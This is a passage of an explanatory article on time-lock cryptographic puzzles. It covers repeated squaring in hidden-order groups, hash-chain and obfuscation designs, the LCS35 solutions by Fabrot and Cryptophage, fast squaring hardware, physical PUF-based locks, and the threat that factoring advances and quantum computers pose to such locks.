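Later designs avoid the leak by using only squares. In one encryption scheme, Katz and colleagues square the message, multiply it by the mask and let the reader take an ordinary square root at the end. Every possible message then gives a symbol of +1. They still have to assume that the mask looks like a random square to anyone who hasn't finished the chain, because their theorem covers only calculating the complete mask and they saw no way to extend it to partial information. Another option is to hash *b* before using it as the mask. With an ideal hash function, a solver who lacks even part of *b* learns nothing about the output.

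### The size of the group has to stay secret

The numbers below *n* that share no factor with it form a *group* under multiplication modulo *n*. The creator's shortcut works because φ(*n*) is the size, or *order*, of this group, and anyone who knows a group's order can use it to shrink a huge exponent.

If a creator squared modulo a single public prime, such as 23, to avoid using secret primes, everyone would know that the group's order is 22. Dividing 1024 by 22 leaves 12, so 2^1024 and 2^12 leave the same remainder when divided by 23, namely 2. With a 2048-bit prime, the same shortcut would let every solver replace a trillion squarings with about 3,000 multiplications.

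Rotem, Segev and Shahaf prove in *Generic-Group Delay Functions Require Hidden-Order Groups* that replacing squaring with another function would not give a delay in a group of known order, if the function uses only the group operation and tests of equality. Such a function would have been convenient, because cryptographers have closely studied many groups of known order, including the elliptic curves that protect much of the web's traffic.

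The attacker treats the function's inputs as unknowns, as in school algebra, and tracks each step symbolically by adding exponents, which requires no group operations. This gives the output as a product of powers of the inputs, with exponents that may be enormous. Because the attacker knows the group's order, they can reduce the exponents and calculate the powers quickly. For repeated squaring, this takes one processor and a number of group operations roughly proportional to the number of digits in the order.

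Someone could design a function to disrupt the tracking by making it branch on whether two intermediate results are equal. But each unexpected equality narrows the possible inputs, and this can happen at most as many times as the number of input elements multiplied by the number of prime factors of the order. The attacker can therefore handle these branches by using more processors.

The two main candidates for a group of hidden order are the numbers modulo *n* and the *class group of an imaginary quadratic field*. With the numbers modulo *n*, someone has to choose the primes and then erase them. Anyone can define a class group from a single public negative number, and nobody knows how to calculate the group's order efficiently when that number is large, so there are no secret primes to erase. Rotem and colleagues note that cryptographers have studied class groups less than other groups.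 In *On Time-Lock Cryptographic Assumptions in Abelian Hidden-Order Groups*, van Baarsen and Stevens extend the strong algebraic group model to a wider family of groups that includes class groups.

The group's unknown order is also a drawback for a lock, because the lock's creator has no shortcut either. Cap's method of making many puzzles from one precomputed result can avoid this problem if someone does the *t* squarings once and publishes the result.

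The theorem of Rotem and colleagues doesn't cover functions that use the way group elements are written down, for example by scrambling the digits at every step. Such a function can resist being sped up by parallel computing even if everyone knows the group's order. But the scrambling destroys the structure that a creator's shortcut relies on, which makes the function in effect a hash chain.

### Chains of hashes

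A hash chain needs no group or secret primes. Unlike repeated squaring, it also has a proof that solvers can't skip steps, as long as the hash function behaves like a *random oracle*. This is an imaginary function that returns an unpredictable output for every new input and the same output whenever an input is repeated.

Mahmoody and colleagues prove this for a version of the trick in which the creator prepares many segments at the same time. The creator picks random strings x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. With H as the hash function and ⊕ as exclusive-or, the creator publishes

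x₀, H(x₀) ⊕ x₁, H(x₁) ⊕ x₂, …, H(xₙ₋₁) ⊕ xₙ

and uses the last string, xₙ, to lock the content key. The creator knows all the strings from the start and can calculate every hash at once. A solver knows only x₀. Hashing it uncovers x₁, hashing that uncovers x₂, and so on. Until the solver has hashed one string, the next is completely hidden, and the chance of guessing it is negligible. Opening the lock therefore takes *n* rounds of hashing, one after another, even for a solver with a huge number of processors.

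The published puzzle grows with the delay because it has one entry per hash. Mahmoody and colleagues fix this by replacing each hash with a long chain of hashes. A puzzle made of a thousand chains that each take a day to compute then takes almost three years to solve, but at 32 bytes per entry it takes up only about 32 kilobytes.

The creator still has to calculate every hash in the lock. Mahmoody and colleagues proved that, with hashing alone, a parallel solver never needs many more rounds than the number of hashes the creator calculated, so a cleverer use of hashing can't avoid this work.

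Their proof describes an attacker who repeatedly runs the honest solver's program without consulting the real hash function:

1. When the program asks for a hash that the attacker already knows, the attacker supplies it. Otherwise the attacker makes up a random answer.
2. At the end of the run, the attacker looks up the true hashes of all the inputs that came up, in one parallel batch, and then starts the program again.
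3. After a randomly chosen number of runs, the attacker stops and gives the program's latest output as the answer.

A made-up answer can cause an error only if the creator hashed the same input when making the puzzle. Otherwise the puzzle doesn't depend on the true hash, and a random value works just as well. If the creator calculated 1,000 hashes, at most 1,000 runs can go wrong, because the attacker learns at least one new hash of the creator's from each run that does. An attacker who picks the stopping point at random from 10,000 runs therefore has a failure rate at most 10 percentage points higher than the honest solver's. The attack takes at most 10,000 rounds of real hashing, even if the honest solver needs a billion.

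This attack is impractical for opening a lock early because the attacker has to run the honest solver's program up to 10,000 times, and each run may take as long as solving the puzzle honestly. The theorem counts only calls to the hash function and ignores all other computing. It shows that if a puzzle takes far longer to open than to make, some of the delay must come from something other than hashing. Mahmoody and colleagues saw no reason why that had to be factoring, and mentioned lattice problems as a possibility.

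### Building a lock on any sequential problem

A discovery about repeated squaring could break every lock that uses it. Bitansky and colleagues designed a puzzle that doesn't depend on any single problem. It uses a *randomized encoding*, which scrambles a program together with its input. Anyone can run the scrambled version and get the right output, but can learn nothing else about what the program does.

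To make the puzzle, the creator writes a program that does nothing for *t* steps and then outputs the key, and publishes an encoded version of the program. A solver should not be able to skip the idle steps, assuming there is some yes-or-no problem that takes *t* steps to solve however many computers work on it in parallel. A second program could spend *t* steps solving an instance of that problem, then output one key if the answer is yes and another if it is no. Once encoded, this program looks the same as an idle program with the same output. A method for extracting the key early from the idle program would therefore also work on the second program, and would reveal the answer to the hard problem early, which the assumption rules out.

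The creator does not need to know which problem is hard. It is enough that one exists, and that every fast parallel method fails on at least some of its instances. By contrast, the 1996 puzzle works only if squaring is slow for nearly every modulus and starting number a creator might pick. Bitansky and colleagues also show that no time-lock puzzle of any kind could exist without such a hard problem.

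The difficulty lies in the encoding. Bitansky and colleagues describe three versions, and the cheaper the puzzle is to make, the more they have to assume:

| Version | What the encoding relies on | Creator's work | Size of the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Indistinguishability obfuscation | Almost independent of *t* | Almost independent of *t* |
| With preparation | A strong assumption about lattice problems | Proportional to *t* once, then small for each puzzle | One shared part proportional to *t* |
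| Weak | One-way functions, which most cryptography already needs | Proportional to *t*, but quick with enough processors | Proportional to *t* |

Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that, if two programs are equally long and behave identically, nobody can tell their rewritten forms apart. *Time-lock encryption* described obfuscation as computationally impractical as of 2017. The other two versions avoid obfuscation but produce enormous puzzles. At one byte per step, a trillion-step lock would take up a terabyte to protect a 32-byte key.

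Bitansky and colleagues also considered a simpler design based on obfuscation. The creator publishes an obfuscated program and a digitally signed ticket numbered 1. When given a valid ticket, the program returns the next one, until it receives ticket number *t* and outputs the key. The solver has to collect the tickets in order, since only the program can sign new ones. The design looks plausible as a time lock, but they saw no way to analyse its security.

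Most designs still depended on squaring in 2024. Timed commitments are sealed messages that others can force open after a delay if the sender refuses to reveal them. In *Black-Box Timed Commitments from Time-Lock Puzzles*, Abusalah and Avitabile wrote that every known timed commitment scheme relied on repeated squaring in a group of hidden order, which they called a "security bottleneck". They showed how to build a timed commitment from any time-lock puzzle and two standard tools, so that designers could switch puzzles if squaring failed.

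A puzzle that is secure on its own may not be secure inside a larger system. In *Challenges in Timed-Cryptography*, Eldefrawy, Terner and Yung argue that the foundations of the field are still poorly understood after more than 25 years, and that existing methods of analysis give no sound way to build protocols for several parties out of locks that expire. A proof that one sealed bid stays closed for an hour doesn't automatically cover an auction with hundreds of bids, where people can see and react to each other's puzzles before the locks open.

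## Can a number of squarings be matched to a calendar date?

Rivest designed his puzzle to last 35 years, but it lasted 20. It is the best-documented test of whether a puzzle's creator can predict the speed of future computers. The squarings were as hard to avoid as Rivest intended, but each one became far faster than he expected.

### How Rivest chose the number

In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science (LCS) celebrated its 35th anniversary with a time capsule. The laboratory would open it after 35 years, or sooner if someone solved LCS35, a puzzle that Rivest supplied.

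In *Program to create "Time-Lock Puzzle" for LCS35 Time Capsule*, Rivest (1999) assumed that a computer of the time could do 3,000 squarings a second with a 2048-bit modulus, or 94.6 billion a year. He also assumed that speeds would grow by 22% a year through 2012 and by 7.5% a year after that. The program adds up 35 years of work by a solver who switches to a faster machine every year. The total is *t* = 79,685,186,856,218 squarings, about 842 times the first year's work.

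The growth rates came from a 1997 semiconductor industry roadmap. In a passage quoted in The Register's *Self-taught Belgian bloke cracks crypto conundrum* (2019), Rivest expected chips to become about 13 times faster by 2012, with clocks running at about 10 GHz. He thought another fivefold speedup might be possible by 2034.

On this schedule, a solver who started on the first day would have done only 22% of the squarings after 20 years, and would do 60% of them in the last ten. The opening date therefore depended mostly on speeds in the later years, which were the hardest to predict.

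### Two solutions in one spring

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, came across the puzzle in 2015. He ran the computation on one core of his home PC, using GMP, a free library for arithmetic on very large numbers. He finished on 15 April 2019 and uncovered a message that began "!!! Happy Birthday LCS !!!".

Rivest gives the computing time as three years and three months, while MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* gives three and a half years. Wired's *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle* (2019) reports that the PC ran day and night except during holidays and power cuts, so the longer figure may include those interruptions. Åberg (2019), in *GMP used during 3 and a half years to solve MIT's LCS35*, quotes Fabrot's estimate of about 22 minutes per billion squarings, which is roughly 760,000 squarings a second, or 3.3 years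 for the whole puzzle.

The day after Fabrot emailed MIT, another team, called Cryptophage, wrote to say that it would have the answer on 10 May. The collaboration, led by former Intel engineer Simon Peffers, had started in mid-March, using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure for a particular task. It finished on the day it had predicted, after about two months. Desnogues (2019), in the same email discussion as Åberg, gives its speed as 70 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) per squaring, or about 14 million squarings a second. Finishing in the 61 days reported by The Register would require about 15 million a second.

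Fabrot had been computing for about three years before Cryptophage began, but he won by only 25 days. If the team had started in mid-February, it would have beaten him. An early start helps little when hardware is improving quickly. If a solver had started in 1999 and bought a new PC every year, and speeds had grown steadily from Rivest's 3,000 squarings a second to Fabrot's 760,000, the solver would have finished in about 2016, after half the intended delay but only three years before Fabrot.

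The creator of a puzzle can't see how far solvers have got. Fabrot told only close friends what he was doing, because anyone with a faster processor could have overtaken him. In a talk after the puzzle was solved, Rivest said he'd had no idea that someone was working on it. Fabrot heard of another team that was about 75% of the way through and developing a custom chip.

### Why the forecast was too slow

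Rivest's estimate of the starting speed was about right, but he underestimated how quickly speeds would grow. In the GMP discussion, Fabrot (2019) compared the starting speed with tests of an old version of the library on hardware from 1999, which gave about 3,600 squarings a second when adjusted to a 500 MHz processor. Rivest's schedule allowed for about 56,000 squarings a second in 2015 and 207,000 in 2033, when the puzzle was due to end. Fabrot's PC was already more than three times as fast as the 2033 figure.

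A 500 MHz processor doing 3,000 squarings a second spends about 167,000 clock cycles on each. Fabrot's processor ran at about 3.9 GHz and needed about 5,150 cycles. Its clock was about 8 times faster and it used about 32 times fewer cycles per squaring, which together explain the 250-fold gain. Rivest's forecast of clock speeds was too optimistic, since ordinary processors never reached 10 GHz, but it left out the larger gain, which came from needing fewer cycles.

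Fabrot attributed this gain to better algorithms, instructions that take fewer cycles and the move from 32-bit to 64-bit processors. Squaring a 2048-bit number takes 2,080 multiplications on a 32-bit processor but only 528 on a 64-bit one.

Better code could have shortened Fabrot's own run. He thought a modern processor with GMP could solve the puzzle in about two years. Granlund (2019), a GMP developer, ran a test that Fabrot (2019) had posted to the discussion and finished its 40 million squarings in 36 seconds on a comparable PC, a rate that would solve LCS35 in 2.3 years. The much newer M3 laptop that Cap timed in a web browser would need about six years, presumably because browser code uses the processor less efficiently. A creator who measures speed with convenient software may therefore set a delay that a better programmer can cut by more than half on the same machine.

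### How a chip can square in 70 nanoseconds

An ordinary processor has only a few multipliers and reuses them for each part of a squaring. The Cryptophage circuit, designed by Erdinç Öztürk of Sabancı University, spreads the work of one squaring across the whole chip. Jane Street's *Really Low Latency Multipliers and Cryptographic Puzzles* explains how this kind of circuit avoids the slowest parts of the arithmetic.

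Carrying is one slow part of squaring a large number. Adding 1 to 999,999 changes every digit because each carry causes the next, and in a 2048-bit number a carry may have to pass through thousands of bits. Öztürk's circuit splits the number into 16-bit digits and gives each digit a spare bit to hold a carry. A carry then moves only to the neighbouring digit, and the circuit handles it in the next round.

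The circuit also has to add up the results of all the small multiplications. The middle columns have about 1,200 entries, which would take far too long to add one at a time, so the circuit adds many groups of entries at once, then combines their totals in the same way. This way, the whole sum takes about a dozen levels of gates.

Division is slow too, so the circuit replaces it with a table. The earlier worked example shows how. It had a modulus of 253, and at one point the solver squared 81 to get 6,561. In binary, 6,561 is 4096 + 2048 + 256 + 161. The designer can work out in advance that 4096, 2048 and 256 leave remainders of 48, 24 and 3 when divided by 253. The circuit only has to look these up and add them to the remaining 161:

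48 + 24 + 3 + 161 = 236

This is the correct remainder, and the circuit computed it without dividing. The table depends on the modulus, but a solver knows the modulus from the day the puzzle appears.

None of this breaks the sequentiality assumption, because all the parallel work happens inside a single squaring. Rivest told MIT CSAIL that the challenge of doing 80 trillion squarings "remains unbroken".

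Peffers's team used FPGAs in Amazon's cloud. These cost $1.65 an hour later that year, according to Supranational's *VDF FPGA Competition Round 1 Report* (2019), so two months would have cost only about $2,400. Rivest and colleagues had argued in 1996 that ordinary people could buy hardware nearly as fast as an intelligence agency's. By 2019, ordinary people could rent hardware 19 times faster than a good PC, but they needed a specialist to design the circuit.

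### What a custom chip might do

Someone designing for an FPGA has to use the building blocks already on the chip. A custom chip can have one enormous squaring unit, as the talk *Hardware Accelerated RSA* describes. Supranational, the chip-design company that Peffers founded, set a tentative target of 2 nanoseconds per squaring for such a chip, marked with a question mark in its *Verifiable Delay Function Evaluation ASIC*. A chip that met this target would solve LCS35 in less than two days.

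The table compares these speeds, assuming that each solver keeps the same hardware throughout. All the figures are for a 2048-bit modulus.

| Solver | Time per squaring | Squarings per second | Time to solve LCS35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivest's assumption for 1999 | 333 microseconds | 3,000 | 842 years |
| Rivest's forecast for 2019 | 13 microseconds | 75,000 | 34 years |
| Rivest's forecast for 2033 | 4.8 microseconds | 207,000 | 12 years |
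| M3 laptop in a web browser | 2.4 microseconds | 420,000 | 6 years |
| Fabrot's PC | 1.3 microseconds | 760,000 | 3.3 years |
| Granlund's PC | 0.9 microseconds | 1.1 million | 2.3 years |
| Cryptophage's FPGA | 70 nanoseconds | 14 million | 65 days |
| Supranational's target for a custom chip | 2 nanoseconds | 500 million | 1.8 days |

Some evidence suggests that the gains from better circuit design are limited. The VDF Alliance, a group of companies and blockchain organisations that includes Supranational, published design notes alongside Jane Street's article. Its engineers tried several textbook adder designs, and the chip-design software brought them all to about the same minimum delay. Power use rose steeply near that minimum. In one test, making an adder 2.3 times faster took five times the power. These results apply to only one manufacturing process, though, and a creator who sets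 a 30-year lock has to allow for processes that don't exist yet.

### Paying people to square faster

The VDF Alliance needed to know how fast squaring could be done, because its members wanted to use *verifiable delay functions* in blockchains. A verifiable delay function is a slow step-by-step computation whose result comes with a proof that is quick to check. It fails if someone can secretly compute it much faster than everyone else.

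In August 2019, the Alliance opened a contest with a $100,000 prize pool. Contestants started with an FPGA design that took 50 nanoseconds to square a number with a 1024-bit modulus, and could win $3,000 for each nanosecond they removed. Eric Pearson reached 28.6 nanoseconds and received $64,200. For the next round, the Alliance raised the reward to $5,000 per nanosecond, and Pearson got the time down to 25.2. The much smaller improvement, despite the higher reward, suggests that this design was close to its limit on that chip.

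A separate prize went to the fastest design that didn't use Öztürk's method. The winning entry, by the Jane Street engineer who wrote the article, took 46 nanoseconds but used only about a third of the chip and much less power.

A bounty of this kind shows that a solver can reach a certain speed, but it can't rule out a faster one. Supranational reported that 18 teams signed up, five submitted designs and only two of those designs fully worked. One of the other designs was meant to run at 24 nanoseconds, but in testing it ran at 40 and gave the wrong answer. With so few working entries, it's hard to tell whether a larger effort would have produced a much faster design. The prize was also limited to FPGA designs, which excluded custom chips. Someone with a faster machine might have good reason not to enter, because winning would mean publishing the design, and a secret lead could be worth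 more than the prize.

The Alliance also hoped to reduce the advantage of secret hardware by openly developing a fast chip that home users could afford. If everyone has nearly the fastest possible hardware, the opening date varies less between solvers. This would also help time locks, but only those short enough to open before much faster chips appear.

### The replacement puzzle

In May 2019, Rivest published a successor to LCS35 called CSAIL2019, after the laboratory that had replaced LCS. It has a 3072-bit modulus and requires *t* = 2^56 squarings, or about 72 quadrillion, which is 900 times as many as LCS35 (ScienceBlogs, 2019).

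According to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*, the new puzzle should take at least 15 years, until 2034. A solver would need to average 152 million squarings a second, or one every 6.6 nanoseconds, to finish by then. That is about ten times the speed of Cryptophage's FPGA, and the new puzzle has a larger modulus. At Cryptophage's speed, the puzzle would take 160 years. Rivest seems to have allowed for custom chips this time.

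A transcript of Rivest's talk gives the target as 50 years instead of 15. It also gives 2^56 as "256" and the 3072-bit modulus as a "372-bit number", so the transcriber may have misheard "fifteen" as "fifty".

Rivest also asked for solutions to 28 shorter "milestone" versions, with *t* = 2^28, 2^29 and so on up to 2^55. These all lie on the same chain, so anyone computing the full answer reaches them along the way. If solvers report the milestones, the creator and the public can see how quickly solvers are progressing, which nobody could do with LCS35.

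*CSAIL2019 Crypto-Puzzle Solver Architecture* reports the first 21 milestone solutions, which its designers computed with a medium-sized Intel FPGA. The last, at 2^48, took about 3.5 times as many squarings as LCS35 but is only 1/256 of the way to the end. Solving the full puzzle by the end of 2026 would have required an average of about 3.3 nanoseconds per squaring since its release. That is much faster than any of the FPGA speeds above, so the puzzle is very probably still unsolved, unless someone has an undisclosed custom chip or shortcut.

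If nobody has solved the new time capsule's puzzle by September 2033, the director of CSAIL will open the capsule anyway in 2034. If there is no director by then, the president of MIT will choose someone else. This precaution reflects what happened to LCS35. When Fabrot tried to submit his solution, he learned that LCS no longer existed, and the director of CSAIL had never heard of the puzzle.

### A range of dates

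Since solvers' speeds differ so much, a given number of squarings corresponds to a range of opening dates. To keep a file closed for 30 days against a custom chip that takes 2 nanoseconds per squaring, a puzzle needs about 1.3 quadrillion squarings. Cryptophage's FPGA would take almost three years to do them, and Fabrot's PC would take 54 years. A puzzle that takes Fabrot's PC 30 days would take the custom chip just over an hour.

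Abadi and colleagues point out that nobody had defined a latest time by which an ordinary solver was guaranteed to have the answer. They propose a "delegated" puzzle, which lets a solver with slow hardware hand the work to a more powerful helper. This protects ordinary readers from waiting decades, if such a helper exists and is willing to do the work.

For a public release, one fast solver is enough if they publish the content key. The creator could pay someone to do this, or run the computation on the fastest available hardware. But somebody has to keep the machine running and recover from errors. Fabrot told The Register that the hard part was having the discipline to keep going for more than three years.

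### Tying the delay to one device

*Physical Time-Lock Puzzles*, the 2026 paper by Sayadi and colleagues, tries to remove the uncertainty about speed by making the solver use a particular device. The device contains a *physical unclonable function*, or PUF, a circuit whose behaviour depends on tiny accidental differences between chips. Given an input, the PUF returns a response that nobody should be able to predict without the device. In the prototype, each query takes about 16 milliseconds, however fast the connected computer is.

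The creator makes a lock as follows:

1. Pick a secret number from a limited range, such as 0 to 999, with smaller numbers more likely than larger ones.
2. Hash the number together with a label for this round, and send the result to the device as a query.
3. Publish the device's response and keep the number secret.
4. Repeat this for hundreds or thousands of rounds, then hash all the secret numbers together to make the key.

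In each round, the solver tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until the device's response matches the published one. An ordinary computer can list the possible numbers instantly but can't identify the right one without the device.

This is a search, like the short-key lock that Rivest and colleagues rejected, but the solver can't split the work among many machines because only one device gives the right responses. Using many rounds also makes the total solving time depend less on luck.

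The device's responses are also noisy. About 2% of the bits change when someone repeats a query, so the solver accepts a response that is close enough to the published one. An error-correcting code repairs the occasional round that still fails. An attacker can save a little time by deliberately skipping as many rounds as the code can repair, so the creator has to allow for that when setting the minimum delay.

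Sayadi and colleagues built the device on an FPGA and compared the number of queries it needed with their predictions:

| Rounds | Puzzles solved | Predicted queries | Average queries measured | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 41,848 | 42,528 | 11 minutes |
| 200 | 100 | 83,697 | 84,353 | 23 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,899,010 | 1,925,477 | 8.6 hours |
| 3,000 | 10 | 5,796,746 | 5,938,065 | 26 hours |
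| 6,000 | 1 | 37,978,607 | 38,549,120 | 7.2 days |

Every average was within 2.5% of the prediction. By comparison, Rivest's forecast of 2019 computing speed was about ten times too low for a PC and 190 times too low for an FPGA. The creator made the seven-day puzzle in about two minutes.

This accuracy holds only if the device's enclosure is tamper-proof, because the 16 milliseconds come from a setting that controls how long the circuit measures each response. An attacker who could shorten that measurement would open the lock early. Sayadi and colleagues assume nobody can do this, and their security proof doesn't cover physical attacks on the chip.

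The device's behaviour must also be impossible to copy in software. Researchers have often used machine learning to predict the responses of PUFs, circuits that are supposed to be unclonable, and an attacker with an accurate model could run the search on as many computers as they liked. The prototype is mathematically similar to a type of PUF that four of the paper's five authors had themselves attacked in a 2025 paper. They describe the prototype as a test of timing and error correction only, and say that designing a PUF that resists such attacks is still an open problem.

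The device also makes failed release more likely. Only the person who has it can open the lock, and if it breaks or goes missing, the data is lost. Sayadi and colleagues suggest using it for inheritance, where an heir would receive the device and start the search after the owner's death. As with other puzzles, the delay begins only when someone starts working on them. Circuits also become noisier with age. The longest test lasted a week, and after ten years the errors might exceed what the error-correcting code can repair.

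Sayadi and colleagues mention another physical approach, CaSCaDE, which gets its delay from the time signals take to travel between satellites. Better computers can't make a signal travel faster than light. But the method needs a network of satellites, so it isn't practical for someone who just wants to lock a file.

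## What could make the whole delay vanish at once?

Anyone who learns the trapdoor, the prime factors of the modulus, can skip the puzzle's whole delay, however large *t* is. A faster machine only shortens the delay in proportion to its speed. If each squaring takes half as long, a 30-year lock opens in 15 years, and the creator can allow for that by choosing a larger *t*.

In 2019, CryptoCTF, an online hacking competition, included a version of Rivest's LCS35 puzzle with a modulus weak enough to factor. In *Time Capsule*, goulov and ice describe recognising the puzzle and factoring its modulus, after which Euler's theorem reduced the work "from years to seconds". Contestants solved the challenge 120 times.

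Rivest warned of this when he published LCS35. In a passage that goulov and ice quote, he said nobody was likely to factor a 2048-bit modulus within the puzzle's lifetime without "a breakthrough in the art of factoring".

### How factoring works, and what it costs

The fastest factoring methods work by finding two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Take *n* = 253, the modulus in the earlier examples. Dividing 16² by 253 leaves a remainder of 3, and dividing 19² leaves 108. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is, because 3 × 108 = 324 = 18². So (16 × 19)² and 18² leave the same remainder. Since 16 × 19 itself leaves a remainder of 51, the difference 51² − 18² = 33 × 69 is a multiple of 253. The factors that 253 shares with 33 and 69 are 11 and 23, and 11 × 23 = 253.

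For a large modulus, a computer has to find an enormous number of remainders that factor into small primes, then work out which of them multiply together to make squares. The *number field sieve*, the best published method for large moduli, uses more advanced algebra to make suitable numbers easier to find. Thousands of machines can share the search because each candidate can be tested independently. A rich attacker can therefore factor the modulus faster by buying more machines, even though the squarings can't be split among them.

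The public factoring record stood at 829 bits for six years. A French and American team set it in 2020 with work that would have taken one processor core 2,700 years, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the company's Claude model, and he lists its two prime factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026).

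Lu used the number field sieve, with no new mathematics. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* explains that Cognition's AI coding agents helped move the heaviest parts of an open-source program onto graphics chips (GPUs) and tune it. The computation used about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, and finished in about two weeks. With the same money and time, an attacker could open any time lock with a modulus of this size, whether its creator had set it for a year or a century.

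A 1024-bit modulus is no longer a safe choice either. Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) estimates that factoring one takes 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years. According to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Weis considers 1024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with data centres full of GPUs. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had found a way to factor many such keys as a batch with less work. iXBT's *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports a 30-fold cut in the average work needed for each additional key. Someone with a collection of old 1024-bit time locks could use the same method.

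*Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous monitoring site, extrapolates that a 2048-bit modulus is about 35 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit one. Weis's computation took about ten days and thousands of chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. At that rate, the same chips would need almost a billion years to factor a 2048-bit modulus. Even if engineers made the program a hundred times more efficient and ran it on a thousand times as many chips, it would still take about 10,000 years, so the main danger to a 2048-bit lock is a better factoring method.

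### Findings that the AI companies have not published

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, not in anyone's software. The companies haven't disclosed the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They see no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, by the middle of 2027.

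The creator of a squaring puzzle needs to know whether the discoveries make factoring easier. RSA, an encryption and signature system, uses the same kind of modulus as the puzzle, so news about breaking RSA usually matters to time locks. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA with a 2048-bit modulus, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

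Other hints point in different directions:

- The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the US National Security Agency's advice as a reason to abandon some 256-bit elliptic curves sooner. Repeated squaring doesn't use these curves, although some key-publishing networks rely on related ones.
- Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised planning for problems with anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* reports both views, and notes that Prince didn't disclose what he had learned.
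- Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and "valid" and said it concerned algorithms in current use, as CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports.

None of this shows that anyone can factor a 2048-bit number, but it doesn't rule out progress towards it. A method that could factor numbers with a thousandth of the computation would leave 2048-bit keys unbroken today, and the Financial Times report would still be accurate, but a lock meant to last 30 years would be less likely to do so.

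Much of the public alarm came from a stronger rumour. On 24 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had heard one or both companies had a *polynomial-time* factoring method, meaning one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits. He later crossed out the comment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*. iXBT's *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) notes that even a polynomial-time method might be too slow to use on real keys. It also mentions factoring results that Google Research published on 25 November, which concern slower kinds of algorithm and don't break RSA.

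Some attacks on RSA don't break time locks. In autumn 2026, researchers in San Diego and Nancy forged signatures for a 1024-bit key without factoring it, using about 1,380 core-years of computing, as Xakep reports. They first had to send a huge number of queries to a service that applied the private key to any number it received. The creator of a time lock has erased the primes, so no such service exists. Forging a signature also means taking a root modulo *n*, and nobody knows how to use that to skip squarings.

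### What a longer modulus costs

A creator can guard against moderate progress in factoring by using a longer modulus. The second column of this table gives estimates from Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*. The last column gives the number of word multiplications in one squaring on a 64-bit processor, calculated by the same method that gave 528 for a 2048-bit number.

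| Modulus | Operations needed to factor it | Compared with 2048 bits | Multiplications per squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 bits | 2^80 | 4.3 billion times easier | 136 |
| 2048 bits | 2^112 | – | 528 |
| 3072 bits | 2^128 | 65,536 times harder | 1,176 |
| 4096 bits | 2^144 | 4.3 billion times harder | 2,080 |

Going from 2048 to 3072 bits makes factoring 65,536 times harder but each squaring only about 2.2 times slower. The slower squaring does no harm, because the creator can get the same delay with a smaller *t*. The creator's shortcut also takes longer, but it would still finish in about 23 milliseconds on the laptop that Cap timed. Rivest used 3072 bits for CSAIL2019.

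How much a longer modulus helps depends on the attack. Each extra thousand bits multiplies the work of the number field sieve by tens of thousands or more. But a quantum computer could run a method whose work grows roughly with the cube of the modulus's length, so doubling the length would multiply the work by only about eight.

### How a quantum computer would find the shortcut

In 1994, Peter Shor discovered a quantum algorithm that factors numbers by finding a repeating pattern. Modulo 253, the powers of 2 start 2, 4, 8 and reach 1 at the 110th power, then repeat. Anyone who knows this *period* of 110 can solve the small puzzle from the earlier sections, which asked for 2^1024. Because 1024 = 9 × 110 + 34, 2^1024 leaves the same remainder as 2^34, which is 71. Anyone who knows the period can also factor 253, using the same halving and squaring that factored it from 880.

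An ordinary computer has no fast way to find the period of a large modulus. Shor's algorithm finds it in four steps:

1. Prepare a *superposition*, a quantum state that combines every exponent *x* from 0 up to about *n*².
2. Calculate the remainder of a^x modulo *n* for the whole superposition in one pass. For a 2048-bit modulus, this takes a few thousand modular multiplications.
3. Apply a *quantum Fourier transform*, which makes the possible results interfere like waves. Results that don't fit the period mostly cancel out.
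4. Measure the state, then use an ordinary computer to calculate the period from the result.

For *n* = 253, the machine could use 65,536 exponents, and the measurement might give 1,787. The fraction 1,787/65,536 is very close to 3/110, and no other fraction with a denominator below 253 is as close, so the period is probably 110. Some measurements give only a factor of the period. For example, a result near 2/110, which equals 1/55, suggests a period of 55, so the user has to run the algorithm again. None of these steps depends on *t*, the number of squarings in the puzzle.

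Quantum computers are still too small and unreliable to factor a modulus of useful size. In May 2025, Craig Gidney of Google estimated that a machine with fewer than a million noisy *qubits*, the quantum counterparts of bits, could factor a 2048-bit number in under a week, down from an earlier estimate of about 20 million qubits. Jacobs notes in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* that the machine would have to run continuously for five days, and that quantum computers at the time had only hundreds or thousands of qubits. On 1 December 2026, *Is RSA broken?* still gave Gidney's figure as the requirement and 21 as the largest number factored with Shor's algorithm on real hardware.

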